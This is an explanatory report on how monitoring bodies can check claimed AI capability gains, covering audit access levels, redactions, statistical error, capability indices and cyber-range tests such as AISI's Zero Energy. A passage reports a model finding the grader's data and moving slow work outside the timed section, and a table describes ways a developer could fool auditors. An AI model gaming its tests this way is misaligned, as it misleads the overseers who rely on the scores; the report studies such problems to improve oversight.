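The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act, is more demanding. The International Network notes that Appendix 3 of the code's safety and security chapter requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. This means that the score must reflect the model's ability rather than a flaw in the test, the result must hold outside the test, and another team repeating the steps must get a consistent result. A company would struggle to demonstrate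 reproducibility without its logs.

STREAM covers interpretation most directly. Under the standard, a report should state what evidence would overturn its conclusions, how long staff had to interpret the results before release, and whether they had notable disagreements. However, McCaslin and colleagues designed STREAM to grade only the reporting. A company could get full marks for a clear account of a bad test, though readers could then see that the test was bad.

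### Proofs that anyone can check

In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice president at OpenAI, announced on X that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems, questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who runs the website that lists them, replied that "open" on the site meant only that he didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found existing papers that contained the answers, and Weil deleted the post.

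Nobody had checked that the problems were unsolved before making the claim. GPT-5 had shown a useful skill, since some of these papers were hard to find. But a monitoring body that accepted the post without checking it would have recorded a gain in mathematical reasoning when the evidence was for a gain in literature search. People found the error within days because anyone could read the papers.

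By 2026 AI systems were also producing proofs that a computer can check. The system writes its proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a small program called a kernel checks that each step follows from the axioms and the steps before it. Anyone can download the file and run the check without trusting the AI, the company or a referee. People still have to read the statement of the theorem, because the kernel doesn't check whether it means what its author intended. For example, in late 2025 Aristotle, an AI system from the company Harmonic, produced a checked proof of one Erdős problem in a form that turned out to be fairly easy. The proof did not settle a harder version that an earlier paper had posed.

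A checked proof of the right statement establishes that the theorem is true, but it doesn't show whether the result is new or how the AI system produced it. A person may have suggested the key idea or broken the argument into manageable steps. The system may have succeeded on its first attempt or its thousandth, and the computing may have cost $50 or $5 million. To confirm a capability gain, a monitoring body would also need the instructions that people gave the system, a list of the problems it had failed to solve, and the computing bill.

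For most dangerous capabilities, no program can check a claim the way a proof assistant's kernel checks a proof. A program can't certify, for example, that a model would help a novice make a pathogen, or that the model is doing half of a company's research. Someone has to examine the evidence, and much of it is inside the company.

### How much access the checker needs

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how far readers can rely on an audit of an AI company. At level 1 the auditors take most of the company's statements on trust, while at level 4 they assume the company may be doing everything it can to deceive them.

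| Level | Time and rough cost | What the auditors examine | What could still fool them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Several versions of one system, through queries, with some safeguards on and off; a few internal documents | Any deliberate concealment; abilities that need skilled elicitation; undisclosed models |
| 2: moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Some model internals; samples of training and test logs; computing records; interviews across the company | Sophisticated fraud; long-running concealment; problems outside the samples |
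| 3: high | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models, training data and relevant decisions, with continuous monitoring | Sabotage of the monitoring itself; collusion among several parties; compromised chips |
| 4: very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Everything in level 3, plus checks on the hardware, tamper-evident logs and unannounced inspections by several independent teams | Entirely new methods of evasion; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |

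A company could show its auditors a modest model and keep a much stronger one for its own research. At level 1, the auditors could test the modest model well, report on it accurately and never learn of the other. At level 2, they might notice something odd in the computing records or an interview, but they see only samples and assume that nobody is actively deceiving them. At level 3, they account for the company's computing power, so they would probably find a major undeclared training run. To hide the run, the company would have to corrupt the monitoring system or the chips. At level 4, the auditors also check for such tampering, for example by taking sample chips apart.

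Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for frontier AI in general and level 2, as a near-term goal, for the most advanced companies. In January 2026 they considered only level 1 achievable immediately, and thought levels 3 and 4 might become possible in 2027 if serious investment began soon. Some of them work for organisations that assess AI companies, including METR, and could benefit from more demand for audits. But they also openly describe how much today's audits would miss, which does not promote their current work.

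METR's autumn assessment of Anthropic was probably close to level 2. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked at the company for eleven weeks. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny. Such an assessment can catch carelessness and cherry-picking, but it can't rule out determined fraud. It also goes out of date, so Brundage and colleagues want each audit to list the conditions under which its findings hold, and the findings to lapse when those conditions change.

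### Who pays, who can veto and who redacts

Companies usually attach conditions to access. METR reviewed Anthropic's February risk report under a mutual nondisclosure agreement. It received confidential material on 6 March 2026, sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on 25 March and a draft on 14 April, and submitted its reviews on 27 April. Anthropic chose not to cut or veto the reviews, and METR could have disclosed any cuts. METR was also free to say publicly that it was reviewing the report, so outsiders might have noticed if no review had appeared.

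Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had less control over a joint pilot that METR began in February. None of them could veto the public report, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). But any company could have withdrawn partway through without the public knowing, and each could redact or anonymise its own confidential information. METR explicitly noted redactions only if it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions. It acknowledged that needing good relations with the companies had affected some of its decisions, including how hard it pushed back on redactions. It also left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant.

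An evaluator can face this pressure even when the company doesn't pay it. METR took no payment from Anthropic for the autumn assessment, though it accepted free use of the company's models, mostly to analyse data. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial ties and to observe a waiting period when they move between auditing and industry. At level 3, they want someone other than the audited company to pay. These rules would help, but an evaluator with no financial ties can still lose its access if a company dislikes what it writes. Only a right of access that the company can't withdraw would remove that threat.

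In the autumn assessment, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions and disclose whether its findings depended significantly on redacted material. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. METR conceded that the public would have to trust its judgement more than is ideal, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reported. The spring review, by contrast, was published uncut even though Anthropic had a veto. Readers therefore need to know both what powers a company had and how it used them.

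Even so, METR's confidential access showed the public how narrowly Anthropic had concluded that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research, which readers could not have learned from the public version of its August risk report. The private version expressed less confidence in that conclusion, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated from the private report that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

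### Checking without spreading secrets

Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check but thought they were right. In a post quoted by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish wrote that revealing exactly what drives the speedup would expose commercial secrets and could show other developers how to go faster. The same worry is more serious in biology, where a tester who published every question about modifying a pathogen, together with the best answers, would come close to publishing a manual.

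A checker can see much more than the public does. Under STREAM, a developer can redact the pathogen and the procedure in a sample question, as long as readers can still see how complex the task is. The developer gives the redacted details to an independent party, such as AISI, whose statement about them goes into the public report. Companies already do something similar before a merger, when a separate team inspects confidential records in a closed environment. Brundage and colleagues propose the same arrangement for AI audits, with full reports for company boards and sometimes regulators, and shorter ones for everyone else. To discourage secrecy, they also want auditors to draw an adverse inference when a company refuses access without adequate justification.

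Technology may reduce how much developers and evaluators have to reveal to each other. Anthropic and AISI have tried PySyft, a software framework that protects both the developer's model and the evaluator's test, but so far only on small, non-commercial systems.

A checker who sees both the redacted and unredacted versions of a document can also judge whether the redactions matter. METR (2025) received both kinds of draft of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and obtained further confidential evidence by following up on the report's arguments. As a result, both the report and METR's review went through several revisions.

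Evaluators can also publish in stages, releasing the claim, method and conclusion immediately, giving the full record to a regulator, and publishing the rest when it is no longer sensitive. This works better for commercial secrets, which lose their value as competitors catch up, than for weapons instructions, which stay dangerous. To prove later that nobody has altered the files, evaluators can publish a cryptographic hash of them on the first day. A hash is a short string computed from the files. It would almost certainly change if anyone edited them, and it reveals practically nothing about their contents.

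When an evaluator checks evidence confidentially, the public still has to rely on the evaluator's judgement. METR saw Anthropic's evidence and found that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. Another evaluator might have reached a different estimate from the same evidence. Anthropic could test this without publishing anything more by giving AISI the same access and asking for its estimate before AISI's staff see METR's private analysis.

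## How can a real gain be told from chance?

A new model can score higher than its predecessor on a test without being more capable. It may have had a lucky run, or the test may happen to contain tasks that suit it. A monitoring body can calculate how large a gap luck could plausibly produce if it knows how many tasks and attempts each score is based on.

### Reading an error bar

One of Anthropic's tests measures whether a model can turn known crashes in an old version of the Firefox browser into working attacks. Anthropic reported in July 2026 that Claude Opus 5 had succeeded in 131 of 250 trials (52.4%), against 22 (8.8%) for Opus 4.8 and 221 (88.4%) for Mythos 5. Another 250 trials would probably give each model a slightly different score. The standard error is the typical distance between a measured score and the score the model would get over endless trials. For a success rate *p* over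 *n* independent trials, it is

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n).

The standard error of Opus 5's 52.4% score is √(0.524 × 0.476/250), or about 3.2 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score, so here it runs from about 46% to 59%.

Readers often meet a score such as "70% ± 8" with no explanation of the "±". It may mean one standard error, or it may mean half the width of a 95% interval, which is about twice as large. Suppose that a new model scores 70% ± 8 and an old one 50% ± 8. The standard error of the gap between two independent scores is

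SE(gap) = √(SE₁² + SE₂²).

If "±" marks a 95% interval, the standard error is about 4.1 points for each score and 5.8 for the gap. Fewer than one in a thousand comparisons between equally good models would then show a gap of 20 points or more. If "±" marks one standard error, the gap's standard error is 11.3 points, and about one in thirteen such comparisons would show a gap that large. The same two scores can therefore be strong or rather weak evidence of a gain, and only the tester can confirm which meaning of "±" applies.

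Checking whether two intervals overlap can miss a real gain. If the old model had scored 58%, the two models' 95% intervals would overlap between 62% and 66%, but the 12-point gap would be slightly more than twice its standard error.

### Fifty crashes, five attempts each

The formula for the standard error assumes that each trial is independent of the others. The 250 Firefox trials came from only 50 categories of crash, with five attempts at each. A model that can exploit a particular crash once will probably manage it again, so the fifth attempt adds much less information than the first. To correct for this, a statistician divides the number of trials by

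1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where *m* is the number of attempts per category and *ρ* is the correlation between attempts, which here runs from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (always the same result). With a correlation of 0.5, the 250 trials are worth about 83 independent ones, and Opus 5's standard error rises from 3.2 points to 5.5. With a correlation of 1, they are worth 50 and the standard error is 7.1. Opus 5 led Opus 4.8 by almost 44 points, which is more than five standard errors of the gap even in that worst case. Luck does not explain a lead that large.

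Chance is harder to rule out when a test has few tasks. Anthropic also ran nine simulated attacks from CyScenarioBench, a private test by Irregular. Opus 5 solved 33.7% of them on average, against 24.4% for Opus 4.8 and 47.0% for Mythos 5. A single attack that Opus 5 always solved and Opus 4.8 never did would be worth 11 points, more than Opus 5's whole lead over Opus 4.8. Running each attack a hundred times would show very precisely how the models compare on these nine, but not how they compare on other attacks.

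In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, AISI accounts for both kinds of luck with a method called the bootstrap. A computer builds 1,000 artificial versions of the results by drawing tasks at random, then drawing runs of those tasks, and repeats the whole analysis on each version. The spread of the 1,000 answers shows how much the result depends on which tasks and runs happened to be in the data.

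### Comparing models task by task

Testers can get more out of the same data if both models attempted the same tasks. Suppose that an old model solves 50 of 100 tasks and a new one solves 60. Treated as two separate percentages, the scores differ by 10 points with a standard error of 7, which could easily be luck. The task-by-task results might look like this:

| | Old model solves | Old model fails |
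|---|---|---|
| New model solves | 48 | 12 |
| New model fails | 2 | 38 |

The two models get the same result on 86 tasks, which give no reason to prefer either. On the other 14, the new model wins 12 times. If the models were equally good, each of those 14 would be a coin toss, and a split at least as uneven as 12 to 2, in either direction, would happen only about 1.3% of the time.

Pairing works because some tasks are hard for every model and others are easy. Comparing the models task by task removes this variation, which would otherwise obscure the difference between them. Pairing helps much less if the models are good at different things. If the new model had solved 30 tasks that the old one failed, and failed 20 that the old one solved, the gap would still be 10 points, but pairing would not make it more convincing.

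When testers run each task several times, they can subtract one model's success rate on each task from the other's and calculate the standard error from those differences. A monitoring body that receives only the two overall percentages can't do this, so it should ask for the results on each task.

### Ten attempts at a network

Some tests are too expensive to repeat often. In "The Last Ones", a cyber range (a simulated computer network), a model must carry out a 32-step attack that AISI thinks would take a person about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, in 3 of 10 attempts. A newer checkpoint of the model, which AISI received later, succeeded in 6 of 10.

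The success rate had doubled, from 3 in 10 runs to 6 in 10, but chance could explain the change. Fisher's exact test gives the probability that randomly dividing these 20 runs into two groups of ten would split the nine successes at least as unevenly as 3 and 6. This probability, called a p-value, is 0.37, so a gap at least this large would appear more than a third of the time even if the checkpoints were equally good. Anthropic has since published AISI's result for an early checkpoint of Opus 5, which finished the attack in 8 of 10 attempts. Even 8 against 3 gives a p-value of 0.07. AISI called Opus 5 comparable to the Mythos models on this range, and ten runs can't support a much stronger claim.

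A high p-value doesn't show that two models are equal either. If the true success rates were 30% and 60%, a tester would need about 40 runs of each checkpoint to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Each run can use up to 100 million tokens, so this would be expensive. AISI had better grounds for calling the newer checkpoint stronger, because it also finished "Cooling Tower", a simulated attack on an industrial control system that the earlier one had failed to finish.

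Unbroken failure is particularly easy to misread. If a model's true success rate is *p*, it will fail ten independent attempts in a row with probability (1 − p)^10. Setting that equal to 0.05 gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.259.

Ten failures out of ten are therefore compatible with a model that succeeds about a quarter of the time, which would be quite good enough for an attacker who can keep trying. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 1%, a tester would need about 300 failures without a success. The calculation also works in the other direction. A model that succeeds in 12 runs out of 12 probably has a true rate above 0.05^(1/12), or about 78%. (Both figures are one-sided 95% bounds, meaning that a true rate beyond the bound would produce such an unbroken run less than 5% of the time.)

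Whether 3 successes in 10 runs are enough evidence depends on the claim. A model doesn't complete 32 dependent steps by chance, so even one genuine success is strong evidence that it can carry out the attack. One checked success may therefore be enough if the capability threshold is "can complete", but ten runs are probably too few if it is "reliably completes".

Testers can learn more from a few runs if they count completed steps as well as successes. The first Mythos Preview checkpoint completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, and Opus 4.6 completed 16. But a model that gets stuck early never attempts the later steps, so the steps aren't independent trials and the number of runs still limits the evidence.

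### One number from many tests

Showing that progress has sped up is harder than comparing two models, because the tests keep changing. Models saturate a benchmark within a few years or even months, and testers replace it with a harder one on which the older models would have scored zero. To study a long trend, researchers need to put scores from different tests on the same scale.

They borrow one from school examinations. In item response theory, the chance that someone answers a question correctly depends on the person's ability minus the question's difficulty. Because the two share a scale, a system with ability 4 has a 50% chance on a question with difficulty 4, as *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks* (2018) explains. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, apply a similar idea to whole benchmarks. They model a score as

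score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *α* sets how steeply scores rise as capability increases. With an *α* of 2, a model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%, one a unit stronger scores 88%, and one two units stronger scores 98%. A third unit adds less than two points, so a large gain in capability can barely change the score on a saturated test.

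A computer then chooses the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together so that the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks, less than a fifth of the possible pairings. Two models that were never scored on the same benchmark can still be compared if scores from enough other models link their benchmarks. The result is a capability index, which gives each model a single number. Epoch AI publishes an index based on this method, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, according to *Frontier Lag* (2026), a study of how academic papers report AI capabilities. The scale is arbitrary, like degrees on a thermometer, so only the differences between models matter.

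The leading models gained 0.55 units a year on the original scale, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 0.67. On Epoch AI's scale that is roughly 13 points a year, or a little over one a month.

Ho and colleagues found patterns in what a single index number missed. Claude models did better than the index predicted on a test of software repair and worse on GeoBench, a test involving images. An index with more coding tests would therefore rate Anthropic's models higher. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves also roughly doubles its weight, even though no model has answered any new questions.

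### The bend before Mythos Preview

Anthropic used its own version of this index to check whether its progress was accelerating. It covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, so its numbers are not comparable with the public ones. The company plotted the models that had advanced its own frontier, fitted one straight line to the earlier models and another to the later ones, and divided the later slope by the earlier slope. A ratio of 1 would mean no change of pace. Anthropic placed the breakpoint at each of the three models before Mythos Preview in turn and got ratios from 1.86 to 4.3.

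The range is wide partly because of the arithmetic. Suppose that an index has been rising by one point a month, and a new model lands five points above the old line. If the later line starts at a model released two months before, the index has gained seven points in two months, and the ratio is 3.5. If it starts six months before, the index has gained 11 points in six months, and the ratio is only 1.8. For a later line drawn straight from the breakpoint to the new model,

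slope ratio = 1 + J/(s × T),

where *J* is the jump above the old line, *s* is the old slope and *T* is the time since the breakpoint. The jump is the same in both cases, but it looks much more dramatic when spread over a shorter time. The release date matters too. If the company in this example had waited another month to release the same model, the ratio of 3.5 would have fallen to 2.3.

Anthropic also had few good measurements of the new model's level. Most of its benchmarks were too easy for Mythos Preview, so the model's position on the index had large error bars. The ratio stayed relatively stable when the company removed groups of tests and models. The company also checked whether every earlier model had looked like a break in the trend when it came out, using only the data available at the time. It considered the choice of benchmarks its greatest uncertainty, because a different reasonable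 selection could make Mythos Preview look stronger or weaker.

The published error bars probably understate the uncertainty that comes from the choice of benchmarks. Anthropic calculated them by refitting the index 100 times, each time on a random 80% of the benchmarks. Because any two of these selections share most of their benchmarks, the scores vary less than they would across entirely new sets. For a simple average, they vary only about half as much. If the same is roughly true of Anthropic's index, the error bars should be about twice as wide.

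Ho and colleagues had already measured how often a similar method raises false alarms. In simulations with moderate noise, it usually detected a true doubling of the pace of progress within two or three months. But when they simulated steady progress, it reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the period covered. Suppose the pace really doubles in one of every ten periods a body monitors, and the method never misses a doubling. Over 100 periods it would raise 10 correct alarms and about 34 false ones, so fewer than one alarm in four would be real. Ho and colleagues therefore recommend using the method to flag possible accelerations for further investigation.

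They also ran it on real data and found a break in April 2024. After that, the leading models improved 1.95 times as fast as before, just under the twofold threshold they had set for an alarm. A separate study of the length of tasks that models can complete had found a similar change in 2024, and this agreement makes the break more credible than the ratio alone would.

### What the bend left open

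More computing power, a better training method or help from AI could all bend the line in the same way, so Anthropic had to interview its researchers about the cause. The company also pointed out that the index is backward-looking. If AI had sped up the work on Mythos Preview, the speedup would have come from the models that staff were using at the time. The bend would therefore be weak evidence of how much Mythos Preview itself could speed up work on later models.

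A single new model also cannot show whether the faster pace will last, because a one-off jump and a lasting acceleration look identical when it appears. Only later models can distinguish the two. Those models should stay about the same distance above the old trend line after a one-off jump, but rise increasingly far above it if the acceleration lasts.

Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 were back on the old line. Both were less capable than Mythos Preview, so they did not advance Anthropic's frontier or affect the ratio, but they showed that the jump had not carried over to every new model. Mythos 5 was a better test because it did advance the frontier. It scored 161.3, against 158.9 for the best Mythos Preview checkpoint, and was about as far above the old line as that checkpoint. Anthropic concluded that the line had shifted upward once and that the result was inconsistent with gains that feed into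 one another.

The evidence is weaker than the conclusion suggests. Mythos 5 came out about two months after Mythos Preview. If the old line rises by roughly a point a month, the gain over that time would be about 2 points if the old pace resumed after a one-off jump, about 4 if the pace had doubled, and almost 9 if it were 4.3 times as fast. The actual gain was 2.4 points, with a standard error of about 2.7 if the published intervals are treated as independent. This counts against the 4.3 estimate but can't distinguish a one-off jump from a doubled pace.

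In July, Opus 5 became the first Opus model to score above the old trend line. Anthropic estimated its score at 162.1, with an interval from 158.0 to 167.3, and called it statistically indistinguishable from Mythos 5. The company did not see this as a further acceleration, but said the evidence was inconclusive. In October, METR estimated a rise about 1.9 times as fast as before, which was more consistent with a lasting acceleration. It would have been premature for officials to treat the question as closed in June.

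### When the long tasks run out

AISI measures the pace of progress in time rather than index points. It gives models a set of hacking tasks and estimates how long each would take a human expert. A model's 80% time horizon is the length of task, in expert time, that it would complete 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was 16 minutes on tasks similar to AISI's, with 2.5 million tokens per task.

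In November 2025, AISI estimated that the time horizon of the leading models was doubling every eight months. In February 2026 it revised this to 4.7 months for the period since late 2024. At the newer rate, the time horizon grows almost sixfold in a year. To check that the result didn't depend on any single model, AISI left out each model in turn, and the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. It also compared the trend with METR's data on software tasks, which implied a doubling time of 4.2 months. METR used different tasks, so its data provide a further check on the trend, although hacking and software engineering are closely related skills.

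Then Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 did much better than either trend predicted, and AISI could not say whether they had started a new trend. Only six of its tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest would take 12. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five on every attempt, and did the same on the sixth when AISI removed the token limit. To estimate a model's time horizon, a tester has to find the task length at which its success rate falls below 80%. If the model rarely fails at any length tested, the tester can tell that its horizon is long but can put almost no upper limit on it.

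Six tasks are also a small sample for such a claim. By the same calculation as for the cyber range, succeeding on all six, if they are independent, shows only that the true success rate is probably above 61%. A tester would need 14 successes in a row to establish a rate of 80% from the long tasks alone. Results on the shorter tasks help only if success declines regularly as tasks get longer. AISI had also timed experts on just over a third of its tasks and estimated the times for the rest, and it had few timings for the six longest. It is now building harder tests, since running the old ones more often would not solve the problem.

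### Errors that more runs can't remove

Every calculation so far deals with random error, which shrinks as a tester adds runs and tasks. If the test is biased, the result can still be wrong even when random error is very small.

Leaked questions are one source of bias. In November 2025, Anthropic corrected its report that it had trained Claude Opus 4.5 only on the public training set of ARC-AGI-1, a collection of visual puzzles. It had also trained the model on the public test questions. It replaced its chart of public test scores with scores on a semi-private set that it had not used in training. Running the public test more times would have made the score more precise but would not have removed the bias.

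A model can also create a leak during the test. In a forecasting task, Mythos Preview found the data the grader would use and trained its forecasting program on them. In another task, it moved the slow part of a calculation outside the timed section. Anthropic excluded the affected runs, which would otherwise have looked like large gains, and had people check every run with a maximum score.

Changing a test can change which model scores higher. Anthropic updated the software for a virology test so that newer models could use their full range of settings. With the old software, Opus 5 scored 0.59 and Mythos 5 scored 0.56, but with the new software, Opus 5 scored 0.55 and Mythos 5 scored 0.59. Anthropic reasonably did not consider these differences meaningful, but someone who saw only one set of results could have concluded that one model was better.

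Hardware can have an even larger effect. In a task that measures how much a model can speed up the training of a small AI system, Anthropic found that its runs had used different types of processor. It reported that when it repeated the test on a single type, one model's score rose by 59%, and Opus 4.7's advantage over Opus 4.6 grew from the published 16% to 65%. A tester comparing a new model with an old one should therefore run both again under the same conditions, even if the old model already has a score.

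Selective comparison is harder to spot because each number may be correct. Anthropic compared Opus 5 with Mythos 5 on six research tasks and published all six results. Each model won three, so a report of only one model's wins would have been accurate but misleading. Looking at only the best run or only the average can also mislead readers. On "Doing Life", a cyber range with basic defences, Opus 5 reached step 22 of 23, further than any model before it, but completed fewer steps on average than Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview.

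The risk grows with the number of comparisons. If two models are equally good and a tester compares them on 20 independent tests, using the usual 5% standard, the chance of at least one false difference is

1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 0.64.

A simple way to guard against chance findings across 20 tests is to divide the 5% significance threshold by 20, so that each test must meet a threshold of 0.25%. This makes real but modest gains easier to miss. It is usually better to choose one main comparison in advance and treat the others as leads to follow up.

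### What to decide before seeing the scores

Testers can prevent many of these errors if they write down their plan before they look at the results. *Frontier Lag*, for example, registered its hypotheses in advance and worked from a frozen copy of Epoch AI's data. When *Frontier Lag* repeated the analysis with a different capability index, two of its main results kept the same direction. A monitoring body that wants to test a claimed gain could settle the following points with the developer or an outside witness:

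- The claim itself, with the exact checkpoints, the main test, and the smallest difference that would matter for the decision.
- The tasks, and a check that neither model has trained on them. Both models should attempt every task under the same conditions.
- How many runs to make, based on how likely the test is to detect that smallest difference.
- When to stop. A tester who keeps checking and stops as soon as the new model is ahead will find too many gains. AISI has released a tool called optstop, which continues where uncertainty is high and stops once an estimate is precise or stable enough.
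- The scoring rule and the grounds for throwing out a run. People should check surprising failures as carefully as surprising successes.
- How to calculate the error bars, including what to do about related tasks and repeated attempts.
- For a claim about pace, which benchmarks and models to include, which breakpoints to try, and what the next few models would have to score for the body to call the change lasting.

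Testers may still need to change the plan as they learn more. Anthropic found that two extra measures in a test of RNA design separated its recent models better than the original measures did. Its report on Mythos 5.1 included the new measures but still applied the capability benchmarks to the original ones. Anthropic could therefore use what it had learned without changing the benchmarks after seeing the scores. If a new measure shows an unexpected gain, the monitoring body can make it the main comparison in the next round and test it on new tasks.

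## Does a test show all that a model can do?

A test establishes the minimum a model can do. If a model completes a task under recorded conditions, it can do the task under those conditions, but a model that fails might have succeeded on another attempt, or with clearer instructions, a better tool or another day to work. Testers can argue about the most that anyone could get the model to do, but they can't establish it by testing.

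Let *C* be every set-up that matters for a decision, such as all the combinations of instructions, tools, token budgets and repeated attempts that a criminal group with $10,000 could arrange. A tester tries only a few of them, *T*. Then

best result in *T* ≤ best result in *C*.

The left side is the floor and the right side is the ceiling. One genuine success anywhere in *T* shows that the model can do the task. To show that it can't, a tester also needs to argue that the set-ups in *C* that nobody tried would have failed. The tester might show that extra computing effort had stopped helping, or that the model also failed at much easier tasks. In 2024 AISI published a template for such "inability" arguments about hacking. OpenAI applied similar reasoning before releasing GPT-6 Astra, when it said that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capability, the highest level in its safety framework.

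### Twelve break-ins out of twelve

On 1 December 2026, AISI published results from Zero Energy, its hardest cyber range so far. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the range has stronger security controls than The Last Ones, and that its builders did not plant a route for the models to find. The aim was to test whether a model could find and exploit a way through by itself, according to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

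The range simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The US security company SpecterOps helped build it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its security design, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). It has separate Windows networks for corporate systems, management and research. Its defences include encrypted or signed internal traffic, a dedicated workstation for administrators and software that monitors individual machines for attacks. Each model started on a computer connected to the network but had no login for the company's systems. AISI gave it a single goal, to recover the scrambled form of the password for the research network's main administrator account.

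In Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. The median run took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168. The fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, with medians of 42.6 hours and $429. An unrelated infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth run. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model released in July, failed every time.

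Luck can't explain 12 successes out of 12, but an error in the range's router makes it harder to say what the models succeeded at. The error let them send messages that appeared to come from inside the network, so they could reach protected systems without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. AISI described this as starting from "a position of assumed compromise", in a passage Mathur quotes in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. The runs are strong evidence that both Astra models can take over a network like this one once they have a foothold, but much weaker evidence that they could have gained the foothold themselves. AISI will test the two stages separately in the next version.

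Several other conditions also affected the difficulty:

| Condition | Probable effect on the models' chances |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's cyber safeguards were off | Better than for someone using the public version |
| Automated defences ran, but nobody monitored the network or responded | Better, since no one could notice the attack and stop it |
| A set of Windows protections, including one for stored login details, was off | Better |
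| The machines had no security updates from September 2026 or later | Better, if a later update would have closed a gap the models used |
| The network was small, with no cloud systems, real users or outdated equipment | Unclear, since there were fewer ways in but also less to search |
| The models had no internet access | Probably worse |
| No person guided the models | Worse |

The floor that AISI established applies to a network under these conditions. With a security team on watch, the same models might do worse.

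AISI still had good reasons to call the result "a floor, not a ceiling", as quoted by Thesis9. Better scaffolding, a larger budget or a person steering the model could each improve on it. To attack the better-defended systems, the models also formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools, behaviour AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges. AISI thought that a model capable of this could probably do more than the range required. And because GPT-6.2 Astra never failed, we can't tell from the results how much harder a network would have to be to stop it.

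AISI spent five months building the range and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer," its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, told *The Guardian*. AISI's staff knew the network's defences in detail and had watched many models attempt easier ranges, but they still underestimated the next models. An expert's belief that a model can't do something is therefore a poor substitute for testing the model.

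### What the failures of GPT-5.6 Sol mean

GPT-5.6 Sol did not solve Zero Energy with the time, tokens and instructions it had, but AISI acknowledged that the model might have done so with more time or tokens, or with different instructions.

Other tests of the same model also give reason for caution. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that the model found and exploited serious, previously unknown flaws in several real systems, including mobile operating systems and databases. It also solved 7 of 11 long simulated attacks. Irregular found that the model had clear limitations against hardened targets, which is consistent with its failures on Zero Energy. But an official who knew only about those failures could have concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol had little hacking ability.

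The same mistake was possible with GPT-6 Astra. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved none of the "Elite" challenges, the hardest group in a test on real software and hardware. Those targets differ from AISI's Zero Energy range, but someone who had seen only that result might have expected the model to fail there too. GPT-6 Astra also solved 20 of 22 shorter challenges at least once, while Irregular had earlier reported that GPT-5.6 Sol solved all 22. If the challenges were the same, GPT-6 Astra missed two that the older model had solved, even though Irregular rated GPT-6 Astra higher on all three of its test suites.

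How strongly a failure suggests inability depends on why the model failed. The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* pointed out that a score from a cyber range can't show whether a model lacked hacking skill or lost its way in a long plan. The transcript often shows the cause. A failure is almost no evidence of inability if the model refused the task or struggled with a broken tool, but it is a good deal of evidence if the model understood the problem, tried every sensible approach and then repeated itself for hours.

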